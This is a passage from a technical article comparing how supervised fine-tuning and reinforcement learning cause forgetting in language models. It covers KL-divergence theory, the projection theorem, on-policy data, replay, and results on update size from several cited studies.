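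which is zero when $\beta_{\text{old}} = \alpha$. They prove that the two optima are the same when the behaviours overlap.

The comparison changes the target as well as the direction of KL. Working out all four combinations shows which of the two matters:

| Target | Best old share under forward KL | Best old share under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour only | 0 | 0 |
| Old and new behaviour | α | α |

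The direction of the KL divergence does not change the optimum in this model. RL forgets less than SFT because its assumed target includes the old behaviour, which the SFT data omit.

The theorem about SFT describes the optimum, which training approaches slowly. With exact gradients and no overlap, the old share takes 1.8 units of training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) to fall from 75% to 50%, but about 104 units to reach 1%.

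Another theorem covers damage to the old behaviour itself, rather than a fall in its share. Under reverse KL, only responses that could belong to either mode can move an old mode that is already correct. A bound on this overlap shrinks as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at $\delta = 4$ and 0.0003 at $\delta = 8$. This protection isn't specific to reverse KL either, since neither forward nor reverse KL moves a correct old mode when the modes don't overlap.

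*Replay* reduces forgetting in SFT by mixing examples of old behaviour into the new data. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples are old, the SFT loss is lowest when the model produces old behaviour with probability $\lambda$. Replay can also help with reverse KL, but there it helps by putting old behaviour in more of the batches. If the policy produces old behaviour once in 1,000 samples, about 94% of batches of 64 contain none. If replay supplies 5% of each batch on average, that falls to about 4%. Reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient correct, and no weight has to be larger than about 1.05.

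Real RL probably does not have a target of the assumed kind. When the KL penalty is weak, old behaviour keeps a substantial share of the tilted target only if it earns nearly as much reward as the new behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find a similar danger in TTT-Discover, which trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem. Without a strong enough KL penalty, the method's optimum can drop the behaviour with the lower reward.

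RL also forgets little when there is no KL penalty, and therefore no tilted target. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO and found about the same balance of gains and losses as with it, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. The theorem about RL therefore can't be the main explanation for their results.

The model also treats old and new behaviour as alternative answers to the same prompt, but the old tasks in these experiments have prompts that neither method trains on. If a policy had separate parameters for every prompt, neither SFT nor RL could affect those tasks. Real models forget because the same parameters produce the answers to old and new prompts, so an explanation has to show how changing the answers to new prompts damages the answers to old ones.

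### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found such a connection. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used no KL penalty in RL. For each method, they ran dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. RL improved on the new tasks with almost no loss of old abilities, while SFT lost more of them the more it improved on the new tasks.

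They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. Since this required hundreds of training runs, they used a small image classifier. It had learned to sort pictures of clothes and to label each handwritten digit with a digit of the same parity, so any even digit was a correct label for an even number. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much worse it became at sorting the clothes.

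The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the *new* task. A single curve based on this divergence fitted both SFT and RL and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

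This is forward KL from the starting model, but reverse KL explained 93% in the classifier, so the direction hardly matters. How far the model has moved on the new task predicts how much it forgets.

If distance from the starting model causes forgetting, SFT should forget little when its examples require only a small change to the model. To test this on the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues built the correct dataset closest to the starting model by taking that model's label probabilities, removing the wrong labels and rescaling the rest. For example, if the model labels an even digit as 4 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.3 and 7 with probability 0.2, the new labels are 4 with probability 0.625 and 8 with probability 0.375. SFT on this dataset caused less forgetting than RL, while SFT on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit, caused more.

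For a language model, the equivalent dataset is the starting model's own correct responses, which Self-SFT trains on. Yet models trained with Self-SFT forgot badly, probably because five sampled responses are a tiny part of a distribution over text. A model that trains on the same few responses twice can memorise them and move far from the distribution that produced them. With MMLU as the new task, the one-billion-parameter Llama model's KL from its starting point was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO, so training on ideal examples doesn't guarantee a small change.

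Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL and forgetting in their own experiments. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so KL explained about 27% of the variation. One Llama model reached a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing on other tasks. After Self-SFT on MMLU, the same model's KL was just over half as large, but it lost 34.6 points. KL adds up over tokens and depends on the prompts, so the same value may mean different things for different tasks. KL seems to work better for comparing runs on one task than as a general law of forgetting.

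*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) is another study in which KL doesn't fully account for forgetting. It compares the internal circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on scientific questions. RL preserved more of these circuits than SFT, but learned the new task more slowly.

### The projection theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that RL moves as little as possible. They treat RL with rewards of 0 and 1 as repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Each round removes the wrong responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, leaving a distribution $q_t$, then fits the next policy to $q_t$ with forward KL.

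The filtered distribution $q_t$ is the closest always-correct distribution to the current policy. To see this, let $c$ be the policy's chance of a correct response. Any always-correct distribution $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_t) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_t) + \log\frac{1}{c}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the sum is smallest when $q = q_t$. Under certain conditions, repeating the two steps leads to

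$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the minimum is over all the always-correct policies that the model can represent, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Of all the ways to solve the task perfectly, training would find the one closest to where it began.

The theorem requires a family of policies that all give every response a nonzero probability, but the family must also contain a policy that is never wrong. These can't both be true if a wrong response exists, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit. Neural networks also don't generally form the kind of family it needs, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

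A larger difference between the two steps and actual RL is that REINFORCE takes a single gradient step towards $q_t$ before sampling again, whereas the theorem requires a nearly complete fit. The theorem allows fitting errors only if their sum over all rounds is finite. For a policy with a separate logit for each response, the error in each round is at least the remaining probability of a wrong response. That probability shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, so the sum of the errors grows without limit.

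In the three-response example, the closest policy to the reference model that is right 99% of the time has a KL of 0.86 from it and keeps B three times as likely as C. Exact policy-gradient training makes B 24 times as likely as C and ends at a KL of 1.02. SFT on a teacher that always answers C ends at about 2.2. RL therefore ends up much closer to the reference model than SFT on an unlucky choice of teacher, though it doesn't find the closest solution. Sampling noise can move RL further away because, by the collapse theorem of Dang and colleagues, RL then settles on a single correct answer, which might be C.

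A weaker version of the claim still holds. RL can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, so it usually finds a solution close to the original model, while how far SFT moves the model depends on who wrote the examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose own style was probably closer to the teacher's. On one test of difficult science questions, the Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the models trained with RL.

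### How a teacher's style can damage old answers

A small KL on the new task doesn't by itself explain why the model keeps its old answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) works out one possible mechanism in a simple classifier. The correct answer to each prompt has one of two meanings, and several tokens can express each meaning, as "4" and "four" do. The classifier outputs the token with the highest score, and each score is a weighted sum of the prompt's features.

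Suppose the classifier has mastered one task and gives equal probability to tokens with the same meaning. It then trains on a second task, whose teacher is always correct but uses some tokens more often than others with the same meaning. This imbalance is stronger for one meaning than for the other. SFT copies it by raising the scores of the tokens the teacher uses most. The increase depends on features unrelated to the correct meaning, and on some prompts from the old task it can be large enough to give one of these tokens the highest score even though its meaning is wrong.

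Liang and colleagues prove that the error on the old task is then above zero for at least part of training, even though every training example is correct. RL gives all tokens with the right meaning the same reward, so with exact gradients the model never develops a preference among them and makes no errors on either task.

The result for RL depends on the classifier starting with no preferences. Language models start with strong ones, and RL tends to amplify whichever correct answer is already more common. Still, the proof shows that SFT can cause forgetting simply because it makes the model learn more than the task requires.

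### On-policy data, negative examples or selective updates

RL differs from ordinary SFT in where its responses come from and in what it does with the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tried to separate these differences on the chemistry questions by comparing four methods:

| Method | Responses from | Uses wrong responses | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE, reward 1 or 0, no baseline | Current policy | No | Low |
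| SimPO, which trains on response pairs | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models | No | High |

They conclude that on-policy data, rather than negative examples, prevents forgetting. The SimPO results support this, because training against wrong responses from another model did little to prevent forgetting. The comparison between GRPO and REINFORCE is less informative, because both methods made wrong responses less likely and had the same average gradient up to scale. Their gradients matched because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, and this version of GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

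Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison between REINFORCE and ordinary GRPO. Models trained with REINFORCE forgot little in most cases, but they also learned much less. On Countdown, REINFORCE improved Llama 3.1 8B by 7.5 points, against 60.4 for GRPO. On IFEval, where the gains were almost equal, REINFORCE lowered scores on other tasks by 7.7 points and GRPO by 3.4. How an algorithm weights responses may therefore affect forgetting somewhat, even if on-policy data matters more.

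*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation. Other researchers describe the original version as crediting negative examples or a particular advantage estimate, but the June 2026 revision credits selective updates. GRPO makes no update if all the sampled answers to a question get the same reward, whereas SFT always pushes the model towards the example, however far it is from anything the model can do.

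One study trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven tasks in sequence, using either SFT or GRPO. By the end, accuracy on the earlier tasks was an average of 10.4 points below its peak with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, SFT reduced accuracy from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. Removing the KL penalty barely changed GRPO's average accuracy on the seven tasks, although some training stages became unstable and had to be restarted.

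These results don't establish that selective updates are why RL forgets less. When Lai and colleagues discarded questions that the model had never answered correctly, which makes training more selective, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as RL's and much smaller batches. GRPO learned some tasks less well, too, reaching 41.3% on questions about medical images, compared with 62.2% for SFT.

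They also tested replay on a smaller model and three tasks. When old examples made up a quarter of the SFT data, forgetting fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points, but GRPO caused only 0.4 points of forgetting without replay. Replay protects what is in the replayed data, and nobody can store examples of everything a general-purpose model has learned.

The strongest evidence for on-policy data comes from making SFT more like RL. Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts, then ran SFT on the correct ones. This matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's responses, with little or no forgetting. Refreshing the data once per pass was therefore enough, and it takes much less compute than sampling at every update. But it also meant that the models never saw the same response in two passes, whereas Self-SFT reused responses across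 passes. Training on a larger set of responses from the starting model, with each used only once, would show how much of the benefit came from keeping the data on-policy.

On-policy data and small KL changes are compatible explanations. Sampling from the current policy keeps each update close to what the model already does, and the small total change may protect its other abilities. If so, any method that makes small enough changes, including SFT, should limit forgetting.

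### SFT with smaller updates

Joshi and colleagues reran part of the comparison by Chen and colleagues, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size. The "original" settings in the table come from the training script Chen and colleagues released. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, smaller updates | GRPO |
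|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

The worst case of forgetting, in the larger model on MMLU, disappeared, and SFT did as well as GRPO there. Most of the gap closed in the other rows. GRPO kept an advantage with the smaller model, where SFT still lost about three or four points on other tasks.

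Less training alone doesn't explain why SFT forgot less. In the first row, the learning rate was a fifth of the original, but the batches were an eighth of the size, so the model made eight times as many updates. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was therefore 60% higher than before. Large individual updates seem to cause the forgetting, though Joshi and colleagues don't claim to know why.

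Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT and found that it reduced forgetting but never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues may have got a different result because they used smaller batches. The conflict with *RL's Razor* is harder to explain, because its hyperparameter search included similarly low learning rates and small batches, and SFT still forgot more than RL. Those experiments used a three-billion-parameter model and different SFT data, and nobody has rerun them with the new settings.

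Much of the drop in scores may also come from changes in how a model expresses what it knows. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried on three further tasks, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes a free response, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests where it chooses among fixed answers.

They used those three tasks to compare SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), whose teacher is the model itself with an expert's answer in its prompt. They chose the settings for both methods based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on nine older abilities. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentage points.

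| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use, while SDFT was clearly better on law. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but it too could forget badly with poor settings. On average, SDFT took about 1.9 times as long to train as SFT.

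SDFT's results are further evidence that the direction of KL isn't what protects old abilities. SDFT trains on on-policy text, but its experiments used forward KL at each token. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan model SDFT as reverse KL and prove that the student keeps old behaviour if the teacher does. Their proof therefore covers a different loss from the one in the experiments, but its main condition, that the teacher hasn't forgotten, probably matters for both.

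Good SFT settings are hard for a developer to recognise from the new task alone. On chemistry, choosing the SFT settings with the highest accuracy gained another 2.2 points on that task and lost another 7.1 elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues found that, during training, neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the harmful runs from the harmless ones. Testing a few old abilities did distinguish them, and three benchmarks were enough to select the same settings as all nine. The KL from the starting model on the new task would be an obvious signal to try next, since it needs no old data.
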